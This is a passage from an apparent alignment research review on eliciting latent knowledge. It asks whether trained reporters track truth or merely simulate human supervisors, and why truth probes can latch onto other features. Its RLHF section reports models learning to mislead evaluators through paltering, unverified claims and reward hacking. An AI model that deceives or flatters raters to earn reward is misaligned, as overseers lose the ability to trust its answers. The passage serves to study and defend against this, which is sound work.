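A student larger than its supervisor may still lack a hypothesis that reproduces the supervisor's labels, errors included. For example, a supervisor might switch between two rules of thumb from one label to the next. A student might have learned both rules but have no hypothesis that mixes them in the right proportions, so it would treat the switching as noise. Copying a supervisor exactly can therefore take considerably more capacity than the supervisor has. This could explain why students copied so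 imperfectly in the 2023 experiments, and it implies that a strong enough student with enough labels would copy accurately. Larger students have copied fewer errors so far, so if there is a point beyond which stronger students copy more, those experiments didn't reach it.

Treating each label as weaker evidence only delays the switch to copying, because the student's initial bias is fixed while the number of learnable errors grows. Suppose a student starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 that the labels track the truth rather than the supervisor's beliefs. If each learnable error multiplies the odds that they track the supervisor's beliefs by 4, that hypothesis becomes the more likely one after five errors. If each multiplies them by 1.1, it takes 73. A cap on the *total* influence of the labels, for example at a factor of 100, would prevent the switch. Training briefly has a loosely similar effect,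 but a cap also limits how much the student can learn from whatever the supervisor gets right.

A student would learn to copy its supervisor's errors sooner if its pretraining data contained a lot of the supervisor's output. Few of the small models used as supervisors in these experiments had written much of their students' pretraining data. Human supervisors and people like them wrote most of that data.

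### How well models predict people

Several recent studies seem to show that language models are bad at predicting people, which would mean that easy imitation is still a remote concern. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict real survey respondents' answers from their demographic details. None of the models beat the strongest simple statistical baseline. On questions about values from 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a baseline built from demographics alone. They also stereotyped people. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. Larger models had the same problems.

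Other results sound much better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a critique of using models as stand-ins for research participants, describes simulated individuals based on interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations matched a person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person did when asked again two weeks later. A similar project with behavioural economics experiments reached 88%. Hullman and colleagues warn that agreement on some questions can't rule out systematic bias on others. In one large comparison, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in published studies, but also showed effects in up to 83% of the cases where human participants had shown none.

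Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how both kinds of result can be true. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from the average. Models predicted the averages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual averages across 133 questions. They predicted the deviations poorly, explaining 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in four datasets. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

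In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable rather than noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The model recovered about 10% of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%. More detailed descriptions of each person helped little, and fine-tuning on human answers made the recovery worse.

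For ELK, predicting averages matters more than predicting individuals, because ARC's human simulator doesn't have to simulate a specific person. Training labels usually come from many people, so one labeller's quirks are effectively noise for a reporter that can't identify who wrote each label. Such a reporter benefits from copying the errors that most labellers share. The models Ahn and colleagues tested were weakest at predicting individuals, which a human simulator doesn't have to do, and much stronger at predicting averages, which is close to what it does have to do. Their questions were mostly about attitudes and preferences, though, and people's mistakes about facts may be harder or easier to predict.

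Dedicated training can improve prediction too. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individuals' answers and choices with 50.4% accuracy across 29 domains, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. Such a score reflects both knowledge of the average person and knowledge of the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about questionnaire simulations, where a low overall error can hide poor predictions for people at the extremes. An improvement in either kind of knowledge matters to a developer worried about human simulators.

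### How well models predict mistakes

Schoolwork gives more direct evidence, because the answers are right or wrong. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1.7 million answers that pupils gave to maths problems, or on samples of them. Predicting that every answer would be right was 51.3% accurate, and the best model beat this by only about five percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85.4% of right answers but only 12.6% of wrong ones. When asked which wrong answer pupils choose most often, models were right up to 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random guessing. The models could therefore identify common errors better than chance, but a reporter that relied on this ability would simulate its supervisor poorly.

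Newer and larger models do far better when told what the mistake is. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 short questions about what a program would output. Each question had a wrong answer that matched a known misconception, such as thinking that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and". The models first answered normally, then as someone with the misconception.

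| Model | Correct when answering normally | Matching wrong answer when told to have the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 96.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 38.3% |

Here simulation gets easier with capability, the opposite of the trend in the weak-to-strong experiments. The two 30-billion-parameter models perform almost equally well at the task, but the one specialised for code kept returning to the correct answer, which Yeltekin attributes to its training on large amounts of correct code. So how readily a model imitates an error depends on its training as well as its size.

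The test is easy in two ways. The prompt states the misconception, whereas a reporter would have to infer it from labels. Half the questions are true-or-false, so a model can match the misconception just by giving the wrong answer. But inferring the misconception may not be very hard for the best models. Given a wrong answer and a list of 30 misconceptions, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right misconception 98.3% of the time.

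Maintaining a mistake is harder for a model than making it once. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving? (2026)* had seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, play a student who has given a wrong answer and then gets feedback from a teacher. A real student should change the answer when the feedback addresses the misconception, and otherwise tend to stick to it. The models changed their answers at almost the same high rate whatever the teacher said, so they were giving up the wrong answer without having modelled the belief behind it.

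These failures come mostly from prompted models, whereas a reporter is trained. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated artificial examples of faulty reasoning and kept those in which the wrong answer was consistent with the misconception. Models trained on these examples simulated students' wrong answers better. Prompting experiments therefore probably underestimate how well a model would imitate its supervisor after training on thousands of labelled examples.

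Greater capability could also make a supervisor's errors harder to copy. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman (2025)* argues that language models poorly match how people anticipate the next word in a text, partly because the models' memory is so much better. To simulate a person, a model that never forgets a fact must also learn what people forget, though a very capable model with enough examples of human error might need little training to do this.

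The measurements support part of the optimists' premise. Current models are bad at predicting particular people, and models from a year or two ago were bad at predicting unexplained mistakes. But models predict average opinions reasonably well, and the best can reproduce a known misconception almost perfectly. Models seem to be getting better at imitating humans, so the inverse scaling that Burns and colleagues observed is weak evidence about human supervisors.

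### Learning what raters approve of

Companies also train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that raters prefer. Predicting approval helps a model earn this reward, and models have some ability to do it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained models to play the user in a conversation and rate each of the assistant's responses. The models' ratings correlated with reference ratings at 0.39 for a 4-billion-parameter model, 0.43 at 12 billion and 0.45 at 27 billion. But the reference ratings were Gemini's guesses, based on real conversations, about how satisfied the users were. The trend may partly reflect larger models agreeing more with Gemini rather than predicting users' satisfaction better.

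A simulator of approval becomes dangerous when what people approve of differs from what is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* reported that after RLHF, human evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators were often unsure about these models' answers to the reading questions, because nothing had trained the models to give convincing explanations. We would expect these results if errors in the reward had taught the first set of models to be persuasive.

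That evidence is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs, which they think made the set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a longer post of the same title, they say they aren't questioning that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is clear from the reward itself, but it is much less certain how strongly ordinary training leads models to follow it, and we can't settle that from the 2024 figures.

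*Machine Bullshit (2025)* separately found that satisfaction and misleading language both increased after RLHF. More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%.

None of this requires the detailed model of people that a human simulator needs. A model can learn that confident, unverified claims please raters without working out what any rater believes about the question. It also earns reward by changing what raters think, whereas a reporter trained on a fixed set of labels gains only by predicting mistakes that people have already made. The RLHF results show that training can reward a model for exploiting people's errors, but they give little evidence about how hard it is to predict those errors from one question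 to the next, as a human simulator would have to.

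## Whether truth stands out in today's models for reasons that will last

The comparison depends on both how easily a model can simulate its supervisor and how *salient* truth is, meaning how readily training or a probe picks it out from everything else the model represents. Truth is often salient in today's language models. One worrying explanation is pretraining leakage, the models' exposure to human answers during pretraining.

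### Correct answers in the training data

One of Burns and colleagues' language tasks consists of simple science questions, and the pretraining data for their GPT-4 family models very probably contained similar questions with good answers. A superhuman model's training data will not contain human answers to the questions that only the model can answer. The model would have learned the relevant facts some other way, perhaps through reinforcement learning, and Burns and colleagues suspected that such knowledge would be harder to elicit.

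Burns and colleagues' image experiment removes the leakage. AlexNet, the weak supervisor, labelled 40,000 photographs for two students trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. The researchers then trained linear probes on the students' internal representations to predict AlexNet's labels, and tested the probes on 10,000 other photographs. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%.

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Share of the gap recovered |
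|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap, though with only two students this is hardly a trend.

But the experiment made the problem easier in two ways. A photograph's category is visible in the image, so a model that learns which pictures look alike will group many of the dogs together even if nobody names them. Fraud is much harder to see in a set of accounts. The DINO models had also learned nothing about what people believe, so they had no human simulator to use instead. The problem could be harder for a superhuman language model, which would have no human answers to learn from on the hardest questions but plenty of practice at predicting human opinion.

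The chess experiment described earlier was less encouraging, because training on easy puzzles gave no gain on the hardest ones, rated 2,000 or more. Each puzzle's difficulty rating is based on how often people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or higher.

The labels here were all correct, so errors in supervision can't explain the failure. Perhaps the models learned to play the move that looks strong at a glance, which is usually right in an easy puzzle. The ratings are also an imperfect guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model, because they reflect how well people find the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first.

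Results were better on language tasks than in chess. Large models trained only on questions that even small models get right often did well on questions of all difficulties, although adding harder questions to the training data generally helped. Leakage could explain this, but so could the easy and hard questions being closer in difficulty in language than in chess.

### Why a language model would represent truth at all

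Language models are trained to predict text, including plenty of false text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They checked for this clustering in news articles whose events annotators had marked as having happened or not. About 2.1% of the events were marked definitely false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but both were false 0.09% of the time.

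They then built a toy world to see whether this would be enough. Each training example has two statements, such as one giving the capital of France and one giving Churchill's nationality. With probability *ρ* both are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. A model that can tell from the first statement whether the example is truthful will predict the second one better. When there are many possible answers, the average saving in bits is

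H(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

Knowing whether an example is true provides an average of one bit of information when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, small transformers memorised the individual facts and then learned to separate true from false along a single direction.

If this is why real models represent truth, the reason is lasting in one respect, because developers will probably keep using human text. But "true" in the toy world just means the answer that most often follows a given subject. The same pressure would favour a mistake that most writers make, and it gives a model no direct reason to track the truth on questions nobody has written about. A model might still extend its representation of truth to new claims, but that would need a separate explanation.

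The same pressure could also make people's beliefs salient. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax. A model predicts such a text better if it raises the probability of a later claim that the Earth is flat. It could do this by representing the hoax claim as false, or by representing what conspiracy theorists tend to believe.

### Searching for truth without labels

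An early attempt to exploit the salience of truth was contrast-consistent search, or CCS. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true. CCS records the model's activations on both versions and subtracts the average for all "Yes" versions and for all "No" versions, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true, with the loss

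[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The loss does not use the correct answers. Its squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and its other term penalises both being near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns, Ye and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS stayed above 80%.

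A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. If you split the questions into two groups in any way, for example by whether they contain the letter "q", a probe that outputs *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 for one group, and the reverse for the other, has a loss of zero. The probe that training finds therefore depends on what is prominent in the activations.

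Their experiments showed how easily something else can be more prominent. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and many CCS probes learned to detect the added word. Accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, which is chance.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes might only have been detecting whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. That explanation doesn't fit another test, in which Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. The prompt didn't give her answer to the final question, yet almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted it on company texts. Two simpler unsupervised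 methods mostly gave the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues expected better methods to have the same trouble. A person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth, so adding more logical conditions may not rule them out. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people also helps a model predict internet text. This argument is more durable than the experiments, which used models that are now very old.

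### When another feature is more salient

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether newer methods share the weakness, including methods that learn from easy questions with correct labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. The task was to identify the right one. In each experiment they added one of three features, which had no correlation with the correct answer:

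- The prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions.
- One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- One solution was in the past or future tense.

They compared these methods, along with simple baselines and versions that had access to correct answers on the task itself:

| Method | How it judges a claim | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
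| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the model directly | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Shows the model examples with its own earlier answers, over several rounds | None |
| CCS | Trains a probe with the loss above | None |
| Principal component | Uses the main direction along which the "true" and "false" versions of claims differ | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains a probe on number comparisons | Easy questions |
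| Combined probe | Adds the CCS loss to the easy-to-hard training | Easy questions |
| Ensemble | Takes a weighted vote of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None, or easy questions |

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three to the model.

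This resembles the weak-to-strong test in which students learned to repeat a label in the prompt. Here, however, the methods drifted towards agreement with the professor even though nothing rewarded it.

Some of the drift may be sensible, though. Professors are usually right about school maths, so a model that is unsure of an answer should give some weight to what a professor says. A single prompt doesn't show that this professor is right only half the time. This is only slightly reassuring for ELK, because a reporter that defers to trusted people will repeat their mistakes even when deferring is reasonable.

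A test on political statements is harder to excuse in this way. The LIAR dataset labels each statement for factual accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better. A small model may often lack the knowledge to judge whether a politician's claim was accurate, while the leaning is easy to infer from the wording. But it is a bad sign if a reporter answers a different question when it lacks the answer to the one it was given.

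Tests on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result for two features that have nothing to do with belief, toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the task was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that ensembles would help because, even if the most prominent direction is political, some of the others may track truth. One version weights probes by how well they do on easy labelled questions, so a probe with an AUROC (the ranking score used earlier, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.9 on those questions gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. They also combined unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, hoping the easy labels would exclude irrelevant features. Both ideas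 sometimes helped, as the ensembles did on LIAR, but neither worked reliably. A published technique for removing distracting features before training a probe made little difference to the professor problem.

They also found overconfidence. On a mixture of maths solutions and statements of political values, every method assigned about as much confidence to the political statements, which have no objectively correct answer, as to the maths. A user would get no warning that the reporter was judging statements to which "true" doesn't apply.

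These tests didn't include fine-tuning on labels or weak-to-strong training, which produced much of the best evidence for benign generalization. They also didn't include internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label-searching method that worked well on common misconceptions, although bootstrapped prompting is a related method that uses less compute and had similar accuracy in earlier work.

Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, designed a task to defeat it. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun. The model had to say which poem was better, and the right answer was always the one that mentions the sun. With Llama 3 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing.

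No method could have succeeded here without information about the preference. A few labelled examples would probably have been enough to reveal it, so the failure isn't evidence that the concept was hard for the model to represent. It shows that ICM returns whatever is most natural for the model on a given question, and the developer has to hope that this matches what they meant, as it very likely does for "Is this sum correct?"

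Salience therefore depends on the data and the model as much as on the concept. The same model gives truer answers to the same maths problems when the prompt doesn't mention a professor. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a language model on online reviews, without any labels, made sentiment salient inside it. Developers can remove opinions from prompts or train on text that makes the wanted concept more prominent, but it is harder to remove the politics from a political claim.

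### What happens in larger models

None of these failures shows that human beliefs will become more salient than truth as models improve. If anything, the evidence on model size is encouraging. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied three Llama 2 models using simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 7-billion-parameter model, representations of number comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, a single direction separated true from false for both.

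Probes also carried over better to new topics in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark checked that such probes weren't just detecting likely text. The model assigns a fairly high probability to "The city of Paris is not in France", for example, so a probe for likely text often gives the wrong answer on negated statements.

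Other comparisons point the same way:

- *Detecting falsehoods:* a method that reads truthfulness from a network's feed-forward layers was right 70.3% of the time on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 78.4% on the 9-billion one, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025).
- *Prompting:* on seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompts with five correctly answered examples worked poorly for most model sizes, but became competitive with fine-tuning for the largest models.
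- *Suspicious code:* Canavan and colleagues used their number-comparison probe to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 on the 70B model.

Larger models contain more knowledge, so a detector can become more accurate without truth becoming more salient. A more informative test compares a method with the best that correct labels can achieve on the same model. Wen and colleagues made this comparison on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. ICM fell moderately short of training on correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and roughly matched it with the 70-billion-parameter one. In the command test, CCS reached 0.75 on the smaller model when trained on a balanced set, so that model contained more relevant information than the number-comparison probe had recovered.

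Burns and colleagues conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, the improvement in prompting partly reflects how much human question-answering the largest models have absorbed. Almost all the other tests also use facts that people know. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens when a model knows fewer of the facts it is tested on. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a single direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.94 on common facts, but only 0.79 on a harder collection, from which the model could reproduce only 32% of the facts. Even a probe free to use all the activations fell from 0.99 to 0.85. A larger model would know more of those facts, but it would have its own limits, and questions near those limits are often the ones its supervisors can't check.

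The most serious gap is in distinguishing truth from human belief. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their probes could be tracking what people commonly believe rather than what is true. For ELK, it matters less whether truth becomes more salient as models grow than whether it does so faster than human belief. "What people would say about this" is an abstract concept that applies to every topic, so the growth in abstraction that Marks and Tegmark observed could make it more salient too. ICM's results on TruthfulQA suggest that truth was more salient than human belief in a 70-billion-parameter model, at least for misconceptions that people have often debunked. None of these studies measured both kinds of salience across model sizes, so we don't know whether that difference grows or shrinks as models get larger.

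## Whether more capable models will keep human concepts

A probe can only pick out the true answer to a question that the model represents in some form. Today's language models have features for cities, numbers and film reviews, which a probe can find. A predictor that described the vault in quite different terms might have no feature for "the diamond is in the room". This is an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or a model uses to describe the world.

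In the earlier example of a mismatch, the predictor represents atoms, while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues also describe a predictor that uses higher-level concepts than people do. It might make long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, with no variable for what any individual believes or wants. It could still work out what a particular person would say, but only by deriving it from those principles.

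Christiano and colleagues worried most by far about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's internal parts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts, and may not look like concepts to us at all. They pointed to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers recognised some of the computation but little of the rest. The rest may have used familiar concepts that nobody had identified yet, or some of it may have been alien and had no short explanation. They were unsure whether matching the predictor's ontology with the human one made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

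### Finding a diamond without a diamond variable

In ARC's first example, the predictor had a variable for each point in space, and "diamond" was one of the values it could take. That makes the translator's job fairly easy. Suppose instead that each variable records only which kind of atom, if any, occupies a tiny cube of space at a given moment. To say whether the diamond is in the room, the translator has to:

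1. Find carbon atoms arranged in a diamond's crystal structure. A one-carat stone has about 10²² of them.
2. Group neighbouring atoms into solid lumps, so that diamond dust on a drill bit doesn't count.
3. Trace each lump back through time, in case a thief has left a different diamond of the same size.
4. Work out which atoms make up the walls, and whether the lump is inside them.

The translator has to contain all of these definitions, because the predictor contains none of them.

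The predictor also works with probabilities. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that the left half of the diamond is on the pedestal, and the same for the right half. The chance that the whole diamond is there is 50% if the halves always stay together, but zero if exactly one half is there in every case. The separate probabilities are the same either way, so the translator also has to read how the variables depend on each other.

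A person could at least write these steps down. In a higher-level predictor, one variable might cover every night the guards go home early, whether the thief gave up or got away. The translator would need other variables to separate the two cases. If nothing in the predictor separates them, the predictor doesn't represent where the diamond is, and ELK doesn't require an answer.

If the predictor is messy, nobody could write down the translator's steps, because the answer might depend slightly on thousands of features that matter in different situations. People would have to train the translator on labelled examples, which might produce a human simulator, especially if translation takes a lot of computation.

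Christiano and colleagues had some hope even here. They imagine aliens giving us the code that runs our universe, a computer to run it, and a way to watch ourselves on video. Discovering that code through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but matching it to familiar objects might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. But they had no procedure that would recognise the right match in every predictor.

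### Why different learners might converge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more optimistic view, called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, and a small summary captures the ones that do. The diamond has 10²² atoms, but once you know its shape, six numbers for its position and orientation predict almost everything about how it will look from across the room. Any learner with limited computing power should find such summaries useful, whatever its design. Wentworth thinks people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, so capable models should learn roughly the same ones.

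This is a strong objection to the atom-level predictor, which would need a vast amount of computation to do without the concept of a diamond. It is weaker against subtler mismatches. For example, the summary that best predicts a video may be "something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal". The predictor has to distinguish a real diamond from a good replica only if the difference affects something it must predict, such as a jeweller's reaction.

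Researchers have more directly tested a related idea, the *platonic representation hypothesis*. In the paper of that name, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest three reasons. Each extra task rules out some of the internal representations that worked for the others, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Networks also favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to be stronger in larger networks.

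Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, list the ten other pictures whose activations in a vision model are closest to its own. Then do the same for its caption in a language model. The score is

overlap = average over all pairs of (neighbours on both lists) / 10

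Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. But the overlap between language and vision reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

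They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. Their result covers contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occurred close together from ones paired at random. With enough data, such a learner reaches a representation *f* for which

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + constant

The left side measures how similar the representations of *a* and *b* are. The right side depends on how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs 10% of the time and they coincide 2% of the time, that is twice the 1% expected by chance. If every event has a distinct picture and a distinct text, these frequencies are the same for pictures as for text, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities.

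That condition fails in the SmartVault case that matters for ELK. A safe diamond and a stolen one with a perfectly faked camera feed produce the same video, so the theorem gives no reason to expect models trained on video to represent them differently. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations leave things out, and suggest that this limits how far models can converge.

### What happened when others checked

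Some of the reported convergence may come from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarities among all the inputs, not just the nearest few. CKA rises as networks get wider, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, so the best match may score highly by chance.

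Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, recalculating the best match many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data could produce. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they represent as close together, but not in the distances between those inputs.

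Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointed out that in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When they used 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap in the large collections was much higher between two vision models or two language models, at 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore have similar broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Newer language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were no longer more similar to vision models, although the trend partly continued on older tests of text prediction.

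The latest review, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), argues that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Looking for ten neighbours among millions of pictures is also a much stricter test than looking among a thousand, which explains at least some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found.

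Shi and colleagues also found that correcting for the best match can overcorrect. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared models at fixed layers instead, larger models still tended to be more similar to vision models. Whether models converge on the overall arrangement is therefore still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported convergence in the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbour test.

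None of these measures is close to what ELK needs. A real diamond and a perfect replica should be near neighbours in any sensible representation, so two models' representations could overlap almost completely even if only one model could tell the stones apart. Agreement on broad categories is encouraging for questions like "Is there a diamond in this picture?", but detecting tampering usually depends on details.

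*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure doesn't establish what the structure represents. It connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose an animal enters the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses, or it might represent "horse, or cow on a dark night". Similarly, a feature that is active in every training video of a diamond might represent diamonds, or whatever looks to people like a diamond.

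### Better vision, less like ours

Models could also converge with each other while diverging from people. For years, vision models became more like primate brains as they improved. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this has stopped and in some cases reversed. One comparison used recordings of neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that responds to objects. Models predicted these neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, rose to about 70%. Above that, more accurate models predicted the neurons less well. On a related set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 model that names objects more accurately than people do, matched the neurons no better than a small model from 2019.

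Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising the object. The most accurate models increasingly relied on other parts, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained models to use the parts people had marked, the models became more like people and predicted the neurons' responses better. So developers can reverse this kind of drift, at least where people can point to the right features.

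Human-likeness scores that depend on fitting can fail to distinguish between models. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from one model at a time and tested whether the fitting procedure could identify that model. Even with millions of judgments, it succeeded less than 80% of the time. The neuron comparisons involve similar fitting, so small differences between models there may mean little. But the comparison with people's markings shows the same reversal without such fitting. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also reports that people's errors in identifying distorted pictures are more like other people's errors than almost any model's.

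Still, these models name dogs and teapots correctly. They have kept the human categories but changed the evidence they use to apply them. This would matter for ELK when the new evidence leads to the wrong category.

### What AlphaZero learned without us

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. The concepts included 116 that they had programmed themselves and others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The probes could recover many of these at least partly, many of them by about 32,000 of the million training steps. The relative values AlphaZero gave the pieces also ended up close to those beginners learn. This is good evidence for the natural abstraction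 hypothesis, because nothing in the training encouraged AlphaZero to use human concepts.

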